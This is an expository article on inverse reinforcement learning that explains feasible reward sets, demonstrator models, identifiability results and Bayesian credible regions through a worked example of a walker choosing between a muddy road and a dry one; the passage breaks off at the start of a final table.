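# Feasible reward sets and Bayesian credible regions from inverse reinforcement learning

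## Why demonstrations leave many possible reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and searches for behaviour that collects a high total. IRL instead uses recorded behaviour, often a person's, to search for a reward function that would explain it. Usually, a great many reward functions would explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who walks to work along the river may like the river or may be avoiding the main road, and an observer can't tell which from the walk alone.

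People infer reward functions from demonstrations because writing them by hand is hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that even inserting a peg needs a non-trivial reward function when it is judged from camera pixels. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application so far is a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, which a Google Maps team fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. For a product like that, it may not matter whether the fitted reward is the one travellers really have. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitation, where a wrong reward is acceptable if it produces good behaviour, from learning a person's actual preferences, where it is not. Learning preferences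 requires knowing which other rewards would have fitted just as well.

### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Without its reward function it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution and a transition model $p(s'|s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It also has either a fixed horizon or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Once a reward function $R$ is added, every course of events has a return:

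$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The Q-function is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following $\pi$ after that:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The advantage of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is what the agent gains by departing from its policy once to take that action. $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best possible policy. An action is optimal in a state if it has the highest $Q^*$ there, and a policy is optimal if it takes only such actions.

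That last definition is stricter than earning the highest expected return from the start because, as Skalse and Abate point out, a policy can earn that return while choosing badly in states it never reaches. This is a problem for IRL, since no demonstration shows what a person would do in states she never reaches.

The forward problem is to find an optimal policy for a given reward function, and at least one always exists. The inverse problem is to find the reward function $R$ given the rest of the decision problem and either the policy or a finite sample of state-action pairs from it.

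A walker at a fork can take one of two roads. The short road takes 4 steps, and 2 of its cells are muddy; the dry road takes 7 steps. The cells are the states, and the only real decision is at the fork. Each step has a reward of $-1$, and each muddy cell adds a further $-w$. Without discounting, the return is $-(4 + 2w)$ on the short road and $-7$ on the dry road. An observer knows everything about the reward function except $w$, which lies between 0 and 10, so any set of candidate reward functions corresponds to a subset of that interval. The observer watches which road she takes, perhaps on many mornings, and reports what her choices imply about $w$.

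### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer $w$ from the chosen road, the observer has to assume something about how a reward function produces behaviour. This assumption is called the demonstrator model, and the demonstrator is whoever's behaviour was recorded. Skalse and Abate find that most current IRL algorithms use one of three demonstrator models.

In the oldest model, the demonstrator is optimal, so the walker takes the road with the higher reward every morning. If the rewards are equal, she may take either road on any morning.

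People slip, though, so many algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator instead:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

In this model, the walker is more likely to choose better actions but never certain to. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably she does so. When $\beta$ is zero, she chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows, her behavior approaches that of the optimal walker.

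Maximum causal entropy, the remaining standard model, changes what the demonstrator maximises. She collects reward plus a bonus for keeping her behaviour random, where $H$ is the entropy of her choice (how evenly she spreads it over the actions) and $\alpha$ is the weight on it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The solution has the same exponential form, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator may err now, but $Q^*$ is computed as if she will act optimally from the next step on, while the soft Q-function accounts for her later randomness. Skalse and Abate defend the entropy model with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes, because mistakes on the faster route have worse consequences. At the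 walker's fork, both models give the same probabilities when $\beta = 1/\alpha$, because the walker has no later decisions to make.

Economists derive the same exponential formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent always makes the best choice, but her rewards include passing preference shocks that only she can see. If the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, the observer sees the same choice probabilities as under maximum causal entropy. The observer therefore cannot tell from road choices alone whether taking the muddy road one morning was a mistake or the best choice for that day.

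### Rewards that fit too easily

If the demonstrator is optimal, no demonstration can rule out the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with zero reward may therefore behave exactly like an agent with a real goal. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise the first agent must then misjudge the second, so their definition of successful identification does not require this guarantee. The argument depends on optimality, because a Boltzmann-rational agent with zero reward chooses uniformly at random, and a steady preference for one action is then evidence against zero reward.

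Rescaling is the other standard example. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number and preserves their order. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the order if the agent collects the constant for the same length of time whatever it does. If the walker collected it only while walking, it could change the order, because one road has more steps. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because the order of preference stays the same.

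If a reward function fits the demonstrations, so does any positive multiple of it, so the set of fitting rewards is unbounded unless we limit their size. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) therefore keeps all rewards between −1 and 1, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) caps their absolute size. A cap makes distances between sets finite, but it still allows rescaling, since half of a fitting reward also fits. In the walker example, setting the step cost to 1 fixes the scale, which excludes the zero reward and makes a step the unit in which $w$ is measured. It also gives $\beta$ a definite meaning, because otherwise doubling all rewards and halving $\beta$ would leave a Boltzmann-rational walker's behaviour unchanged.

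None of this addresses the harmful ambiguity. Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state problem in which the expert keeps returning to one state. From there, the next move leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The expert may value that state, or it may value one of the other two and return only because it has to pass through that state to get there. All three rewards explain the policy, but they would send an agent to different states if it could go directly to any of the three.

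Modelling the demonstrator as noisy does not solve the problem either. Rawat and Rust give a trivial estimator that always works, which sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. With $\alpha = 1$, the maximum causal entropy model then reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But the soft value of every state under this reward is zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another, and the reward only records the demonstrator's habits. If the transition model changes, this reward still predicts the same habits in every state, whereas a demonstrator with a real goal would adapt.

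### From one reward to a whole set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, then used a heuristic to choose the one that best separates the observed policy from its rivals. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) put a probability distribution over rewards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a probabilistic method on the principle of maximum entropy. Papers by Metelli and others (2021) and Lindner and others (2022) turned to estimating the entire set, postponing any choice among its members. Economists had studied much the same problem earlier, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rust (1987) extended a static model of choice to sequences of decisions, and Rawat and Rust trace the proofs that behaviour alone does not determine the reward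 to Hotz and Miller (1993).

This ambiguity can be reported in two ways. One is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function, within the chosen bounds, that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, or nearly optimal if a paper allows some slack. When the policy is exactly optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so no single departure from the policy increases expected return. The set shows which goals the behaviour rules out, but it does not rank the reward functions it contains. For the walker, it is the range of $w$ for which the road she takes is at least as good as the other.

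A Bayesian credible region shows where the reward probably lies. The analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before any demonstration, and updates it on the demonstrations to get the posterior. Any set of rewards that holds 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible region. Many sets qualify, so the analyst also has to report how they chose one. The region also depends on the prior, unlike the feasible set, which is the same for any two analysts with the same bounds and the same policy.

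We can judge whether to trust such a set by the coverage of the procedure that produced it. Coverage is the share of reported sets that would contain the true $w$ if $w$ stayed fixed, the walker produced many fresh batches of mornings, and we ran the same procedure on each batch. A procedure that guarantees a stated coverage produces confidence sets. The 95% in a credible region is a degree of belief after one batch, given the prior and the demonstrator model. It can equal the coverage, but it doesn't have to. High coverage alone doesn't make a set informative. An observer who always reports "between 0 and 10" is right every time but tells us nothing about $w$.

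### What makes a set large, or wrong

Suppose an optimal walker chooses each morning between a short muddy road and a longer dry one, and always takes the dry one. The observer learns that she dislikes the mud enough to justify the longer walk, but not how much more she dislikes it. Seeing her make the same choice a thousand more times adds no information. The feasible reward set is wide because many different penalties for mud are consistent with her behaviour, and an accurate report includes them all.

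Demonstrations in other environments could narrow the set of possible rewards. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental and distinguish it from representational ambiguity, such as rescaling, which no experiment removes. The economists' survey reports that, with a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, two environments with sufficiently different transition laws determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a reward recovered from a single environment still carries over to small, local changes in the transition law. Since every new environment requires new demonstrations, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the next environment based on how much it should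 reduce uncertainty about the reward.

Limited data also widens the set of possible reward functions. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, the proportion of mornings on which she takes the dry road gives information about $w$, but three mornings are too few to estimate that proportion well. Observing her at the same fork on more mornings improves the estimate. In larger problems, the missing data often involves whole states that the demonstrations never visit, or actions that the demonstrator takes too rarely to appear in a short recording.

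A wrong demonstrator model is harder to notice, because the reported set can be narrow and still miss the true $w$. Suppose that the walker hates mud but doesn't know that the short road is muddy, and that each morning she has forgotten what she found the day before. She keeps taking the short road. An observer who assumes that she knows the roads concludes that mud hardly bothers her, and becomes more certain of this every morning. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write down a demonstrator model free of all such errors, because it would be a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour.

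Inferring the walker's competence along with her preferences requires weaker assumptions, but it brings the ambiguity back in a worse form. A walker who hates mud and chooses badly can produce exactly the same demonstrations as one who doesn't mind mud and chooses well. Observing the agent in many different tasks helps when the demonstrator is optimal, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it need not distinguish between these two walkers.

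## Proofs about the exact feasible set of a known policy

Suppose the observer has unlimited data, and so knows exactly the transition model and the probability of every action in every state. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward exists only because different rewards can explain the same policy. For the standard demonstrator models, we can write the set of these rewards as a formula.

### The inequalities and the explicit form

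Ng and Russell began, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state and a policy that picks one action in each state. Relabel the actions so that the chosen one is always $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ holds the probabilities $p(\cdot|s,a)$, and treat $R$ and $V$ as lists with one entry per state. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads:

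$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays. The demonstrator collects $R(s)$ whichever action she takes, so, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a few lines, only the destinations matter, and the condition is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

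With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n(k-1)$ inequalities, all linear in $R$. The solutions form a convex cone with its apex at the zero reward, because sums and positive multiples of solutions are also solutions.

These inequalities test a candidate reward, but they give no recipe for producing one. Metelli and colleagues work with a form that does, which earlier papers had proved. For rewards on states and actions, and in discounted notation, $R$ is feasible if and only if there are numbers $V(s)$ and non-negative numbers $A(s,a)$ such that

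$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)V(s') - A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi(a|s)=0\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the demonstrator's expected return from state $s$ onward, and it can be any number if rewards are unbounded. The difference between $V(s)$ and the discounted value of the next state is the immediate reward that makes an action worth $V(s)$, so an action that leads to a low-value state needs a high reward. The last term is a penalty equal to the return the demonstrator would lose by taking an action, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ restricts this penalty to actions she never takes.

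If $R$ is feasible, let $V$ be the policy's value function. No action has a positive advantage, and the advantages of the actions the policy takes must average to zero, so each of those is zero. The other actions have zero or negative advantages, and $A$ gives their magnitudes. Conversely, suppose $R$ is built from any $V$ and any non-negative $A$. Then $V$ satisfies the policy's value equation, so it is the policy's value function. No action has a positive advantage, so $R$ is feasible.

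Metelli and colleagues point out that the feasible set depends only on which actions the expert takes, not on how often the expert takes each. An optimal agent mixes only between equally good actions, so a 90–10 split and a 50–50 split between the same two actions give the same feasible set.

A policy with one action per state leaves $n$ values and $n(k-1)$ penalties free, for a total of $nk$, which is the number of entries in the reward function. The policy therefore fixes no entry, or combination of entries, exactly. The observer learns only the sign of each penalty. A demonstrator who mixes actions reveals more, because each additional action she takes sets a penalty to zero, replacing an inequality with an equation.

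The penalty on an action the demonstrator never takes can be zero, because an optimal demonstrator may ignore an equally good alternative. Skalse and Abate also analyse a demonstrator who takes every optimal action with positive probability. The penalties on her unused actions must be strictly positive, which excludes the zero reward unless she uses every action in every state. They prove that this is the only tie-breaking rule under which the demonstrations always determine which policies are optimal. Under any other rule, a reward can fit the demonstrations and still have different optimal policies from the true reward.

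### A cone, a slice and a linear program

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same set geometrically. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected return is proportional to $\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope. The demonstrator's policy, with occupancy measure $d_E$, is optimal for $R$ when no point of the polytope lies further in the direction $R$ than $d_E$. The rewards that meet this condition form the normal cone at $d_E$. This cone is wide at a sharp corner of the polytope and has fewer dimensions along an edge, where the demonstrator mixes two actions.

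Kim and colleagues then add a normalisation that restricts the cone to rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. This makes the set bounded, excludes the zero reward, and leaves only one scaling of each remaining reward. The set still contains the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

Membership in the set is a linear program, that is, a problem with linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. Where $\mu_0$ is the starting distribution, $R$ belongs to the set if and only if some $v$ satisfies

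$$v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \ge R(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,d_E(s,a).$$

The inequalities make $v$ an upper bound on the value of any policy, and the equation requires the demonstrator's policy to attain that bound. The slack in each inequality is again the penalty $A(s,a)$. The observer can also find the range of any single reward entry by minimising and maximising it over the set.

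The walker always takes the dry road, so the fork is worth $-7$ to her, while the short road would bring $-(4+2w)$, where $w$ is the extra cost of a muddy cell. The penalty on the short road is therefore

$$A = -7 + (4 + 2w) = 2w - 3,$$

and it is non-negative when $w \ge 1.5$. Minimising and maximising $w$ under that constraint and the original bounds gives a feasible set from 1.5 to 10, or 85% of the interval the observer started with. The upper end owes nothing to her behaviour; it is just the observer's cap. If she always took the short road, the set would run from 0 to 1.5, and if she sometimes took each, $w$ would have to be exactly 1.5.

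This interval also depends on the reward for mud being the only unknown. If the observer had to infer the reward of every cell, the set would include the rewards of a walker who is indifferent to mud and likes the view from the dry road.

### What noise reveals

In a maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and these probabilities tell the observer much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards consistent with a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

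$$R(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + \alpha\log\pi(a|s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the known weight on entropy and $v$ is arbitrary. This is nearly the formula for an optimal demonstrator. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the last term is again a penalty, but now the observer can calculate it: the rarer the action, the larger the penalty. Only $v$ is still free. The reward has $nk$ entries and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so the identified set has one free number per state. *Identifiability* here means what unlimited data could settle, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same consequence: with a single expert, one can design a reward that yields any value function one likes.

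The step that needs proof is that the reward built from $v$ really has $v$ as its soft value function $V^*$. Cao and colleagues set $g = (V^* - v)/\alpha$ and find that

$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

In the state where $g$ is smallest, Jensen's inequality (an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average) gives $\min g \ge \gamma \min g$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $g$ cannot be negative anywhere. In the state where $g$ is largest, the right-hand side is at most $e^{\gamma \max g}$, so $g$ cannot be positive either.

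A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also leaves one free number per state. Solving her choice formula for $Q^*$ gives the same expression for $R$ with a slightly different penalty,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\max_{a'}\pi(a'|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

which is zero for her likeliest action and grows as an action becomes rarer. The free number is then the ordinary optimal value $V^*(s)$.

At the fork, a Boltzmann-rational walker takes the dry road with odds of $e^{\beta(2w-3)}$ to 1. If $\beta = 1$ and she takes it on 90% of mornings, then $2w - 3 = \log 9$ and $w$ is 2.6. If she takes it on 99% of mornings, $w$ is 3.8. An optimal walker would take the dry road every morning in both cases, because her choice depends only on which road is better, and the observer would report that $w$ is between 1.5 and 10. The Boltzmann-rational walker's choices determine $w$ because how often she takes the worse road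 depends on how much better the dry road is. The free number per state does not make $w$ ambiguous in this example because the observer already knows every other reward.

The extra precision comes from assuming a value for $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same 90% would imply a $w$ of 3.7. It also requires knowing the exact probabilities, but a walker with $w = 8$ and $\beta = 1$ takes the muddy road about once in 440,000 mornings, so a real observer would probably never see it.

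Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the log-probability reward, which Rawat and Rust present as a trivial estimator. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods in effect make this choice by assuming a constant value function, and so tacitly treat the demonstrator as ignoring the future.

### Changes to the reward that no demonstration exposes

Skalse and Abate let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ also depend on the next state, which reveals a kind of ambiguity that is not visible in formulas in $R(s,a)$. They describe each identified set by the changes to a reward that leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same.

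Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions sum to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Shaping is equivalent to changing the free number per state, since it replaces $V$ with $V - \Phi$. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same for every state.

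Redistribution over next states changes how an action's reward depends on the next state while preserving the action's expected reward. For example, a reward of 10 with probability one half and 0 otherwise has the same expected value as a reward of 5 every time. Transitions with zero probability can have any reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that when $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is known, shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to the reward that leave a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator's policy unchanged. An optimal demonstrator's policy also stays the same under rescaling and under any change to the penalties on actions that stay suboptimal.

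Skalse and Abate show that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. Unlimited data from a correctly modelled noisy demonstrator therefore determines the entire ranking in that environment, whereas data from an optimal demonstrator determines only which policies are best. Except in a problem with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that agree on the best policies but rank the others differently.

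The effect of each change can differ in a new environment. The table gives these effects when someone uses the reward with a different transition model or discount factor.

| Change to the reward | Demonstrators who conceal it | New transition model | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | All three | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Redistribution over next states | All three | Can change the best policy | Harmless |
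| Positive rescaling | Optimal; the noisy ones too if $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is unknown | Harmless | Harmless |
| Different penalties on untaken actions | Optimal only | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy |

The shaping in the first row carries over to a new transition model only if the reward still depends on the actual next state. Most algorithms store a reward on states and actions, which means averaging $\gamma\Phi(s')$ over the old transition probabilities. This averaging is a redistribution, and the averaged term no longer cancels in the new environment.

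Redistribution can do damage even when the environment changes very little. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 1,000 for landing in X and $-1{,}000$ for landing in Y averages to zero and has no effect on behaviour. If the odds shift to 51–49, the same rewards average 20 per attempt, which may outweigh all other rewards. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1. They prove that after any change in the transition model, however small, the identified set has diameter 1. Their theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, however, and this matters in the example. If no reward could exceed 1 in size, the shift in the odds would change the average by at most 0.02.

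The corresponding theorem for discount factors again gives a diameter of 1, unless actions have no influence on the next state. If the demonstrator discounts by $\gamma_1$ and the new agent by $\gamma_2$, shaping no longer cancels and leaves a bonus of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi$ for each state visited.

When the mud penalty $w$ is unknown, the walker's feasible set may not determine which road is best at a new fork. The dry road is optimal at her usual fork for every $w$ between 1.5 and 10. Suppose a new fork offers a 4-step road with one muddy cell, with return $-(4+w)$, and a dry 9-step road, with return $-9$. The muddy road is better for values of $w$ in the set below 5, and the dry road is better for those above 5.

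### What shrinks the exact set

Watching the walker at the new fork would help for the same reason. The set shrinks to 1.5–5 if she takes the muddy road there and to 5–10 if she takes the dry one. An optimal walker's choices can only rule out values of $w$, so the observer needs many well-chosen forks. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) and its sequel show that suitably chosen environments can determine a state-only reward up to scale and a constant.

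Cao and colleagues show why two environments are typically enough with a maximum causal entropy demonstrator by writing their formula for each environment and setting the two expressions for $R$ equal. This gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, the entries of the two value functions. Adding a constant to all rewards always produces another solution. If the solutions differ only in this way, the reward is known up to a constant. The environments may differ in their transition models, their discount factors or both. For example, a patient and an impatient person with the same tastes weigh the future differently, so comparing their behavior separates an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to.

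The method fails when the environments are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward by the same amount, the original and altered rewards each fit both sets of behaviour. Near-failure is also a problem in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities.

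A deadline can replace the second environment. Suppose the reward stays the same over time, the horizon is finite, and the observer knows the demonstrator's final reward. Her behaviour changes as the deadline nears, so each remaining length of time gives the observer a new comparison. Cao and colleagues prove that her behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant if there is a time at which she could be in any state, and if different action sequences spread her time over the states in enough different ways. In a deterministic environment where she can stay in her starting state and reach every other state within $d$ moves, a horizon of $d+1$ is long enough.

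Reaching every state at a common time is also necessary. If the environment forces her to alternate between two groups of states, adding $c$ to the rewards in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the other does not change her choices, so observing them cannot reveal the difference.

More demonstrators in the same environment can also shrink the set, provided that they share the reward. The observer keeps only the rewards that fit all of them, so the set cannot grow. A theorem by Kim and colleagues implies that it strictly shrinks whenever a new optimal demonstrator visits a state-action pair that no earlier one visited. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under a reward that gives the same positive value to every pair visited so far and zero to the rest, but the new one is not, which rules that reward out. The theorem also covers imperfect demonstrators with a declared limit on how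 much return they lose.

### Optimal everywhere, or only where she goes

So far the feasible set has mostly meant the rewards that make the policy optimal in every state. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) propose requiring only that the policy earn the highest expected return from the starting distribution. Every reward that meets the every-state condition also meets theirs, so their set is at least as large. The two sets are equal when the demonstrator reaches every state. The occupancy-measure version of the set already uses this weaker condition, since a policy's return doesn't depend on states it never visits.

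Suppose the walker's short road has a gate just before the mud, with a dry detour behind it that makes the whole trip 8 steps. She never takes the short road, so nobody knows what she would do at the gate. If her policy is to walk on through the mud, the every-state definition requires $-(4+2w) \ge -8$, and the feasible set for $w$ is 1.5 to 2. If her policy is to take the detour, the set is 2 to 10. Under the definition of Lazzati and colleagues, the dry road only has to beat the best continuation beyond the fork. The detour never beats the dry road, so the set is still 1.5 to 10.

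Lazzati and colleagues prove this in general for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. In the states she reaches, her action must be at least as good as every alternative, whatever one assumes she would do in the states she doesn't reach. They therefore consider the every-state set an unrealistic target when the observer has only recordings. Even their own set depends on the transition probabilities of actions she never tried, so it can't be learned exactly from most recordings.

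The lenient set is the natural choice if the new agent will start where the demonstrator started. But if the agent starts at the gate, the detour is optimal under some rewards in that set and not under others.

### Several interacting agents

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) extends the feasible set to Markov games, in which the next state depends on the actions of several agents. It replaces optimality with a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. With the other policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary decision problem, so the same kind of inequalities apply to each agent. The ambiguity is worse than for a single agent because one observed equilibrium can fit very different kinds of games, and a game may have other equilibria that the demonstrators never played. Freihaut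 and Ramponi address this by adding an entropy bonus to each agent's objective, which makes the equilibrium unique.

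## Bayesian credible regions and what their level guarantees

Computing the exact set of feasible rewards requires knowing the policy, but a real observer has only a sample of choices. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning combines that sample with a prior over rewards to compute a posterior and a credible region for the reward.

### The prior, the likelihood and the posterior

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her total reward and follows the same policy throughout. Given the reward, each choice then depends only on the current state, so the probabilities of separate choices multiply. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and demonstrations $D = \{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)\}$, this gives the likelihood

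$$P(D|R) = \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a';R)\big)},$$

and Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior $P(R)$:

$$P(R|D) = \frac{P(D|R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}.$$

$P(D)$ is the same for every reward, so the observer can compare two rewards without computing it. The denominators inside the product, however, change with $R$. Ramachandran and Amir fold them into a single constant, which their sampler then ignores. At the walker's fork, that would discard all the evidence about the mud penalty $w$. The dry road she chose has value $-7$ whatever $w$ is, so its $Q^*$ alone carries no information about $w$. The evidence comes entirely from comparing it with the road she rejected. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the denominators, which the fork example requires.

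The analyst chooses the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no information, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both peaked at zero, for problems where most states hardly matter. For planning problems with a few goals, they suggest a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range. In adventure games they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. They also prove that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so its heuristic for choosing one reward is, in effect, a prior.

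Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent that only has to maximize expected return should plan for the posterior mean reward, so it doesn't need the whole posterior. A credible region is useful to someone who also wants to know how far the true reward could be from that mean.

### Sampling with PolicyWalk

With one unknown reward per state, the posterior is usually too complicated to integrate by hand. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. Algorithms of this type take a random walk through the possible rewards, designed so that the time spent in any region is proportional to its posterior probability. PolicyWalk works as follows:

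1. Lay a grid over the space of reward vectors, pick a grid point $R$ at random, and compute an optimal policy $\pi$ for it.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring grid points, $\tilde R$, at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of $\pi$ under $\tilde R$. This is cheap, because with a fixed policy the Q-values are linear in the reward.
4. If another action now beats the one $\pi$ takes in some state, compute a new optimal policy, starting from $\pi$. A few steps usually suffice.
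5. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1, P(\tilde R|D)/P(R|D)\}$, and otherwise stay at $R$. Then return to step 2.

Only the ratio of two posterior densities appears in step 5, which is why $P(D)$ never has to be computed.

A walk that is too short gives a distorted region. For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states $N$, provided that the cap on rewards shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. This condition affects the credible region, though they regard it as harmless because scaling the mean reward back up leaves the best policy the same. Shrinking all rewards by a factor of $N$ while holding $\beta$ fixed is equivalent to making the demonstrator $N$ times less reliable, which changes the posterior. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee fast sampling for a demonstrator whose reliability stays the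 same as the problem grows.

### The highest-density region

Many sets hold 95% of a posterior. The usual choice is the highest-density region, which contains every reward whose posterior density exceeds a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold as high as possible while keeping 95% of the probability inside. No other set with that much probability has a smaller volume. The region may be in separate pieces because reward posteriors typically have several peaks, as Ramachandran and Amir note.

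Suppose the observer has a uniform prior for $w$ between 0 and 10, takes $\beta$ to be 1, and sees the walker choose the dry road once. The probability of that choice is

$$P(\text{dry}|w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-3)}}.$$

Under a uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to this expression. It rises with $w$, so the highest-density region runs from some lower end $L$ up to 10. For a 95% region, the values below $L$ must hold 5% of the probability:

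$$\frac{\log(1+e^{2L-3})-\log(1+e^{-3})}{\log(1+e^{17})-\log(1+e^{-3})} = 0.05.$$

The solution is $L \approx 1.69$, so the region is 1.69 to 10. It is narrower than the feasible set, 1.5 to 10, even though the observer has seen one choice by a fallible walker, and the feasible set assumes a walker who never errs. At the 99% level, the region is 0.79 to 10, which is wider than the feasible set and includes penalties so small that taking the dry road would be a mistake. The two sets happen to coincide at a level of about 96.2%.

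If the true $w$ is 1.6, it is in the feasible set but not in the 95% region. The observation is only weak evidence against 1.6. A walker with $w = 1.6$ takes the dry road with probability 0.55 and one with $w = 10$ takes it almost certainly, so the observation favours 10 by less than two to one. The region excludes 1.6 because 5% of the probability must be left out, and the density is lowest at that end.

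The table shows what happens to the region when the level, the prior, $\beta$ or the data change.

| Prior | $\beta$ | Choices seen | Level | Highest-density region for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in $w$ | 1 | 1 dry | 95% | 1.69 to 10 |
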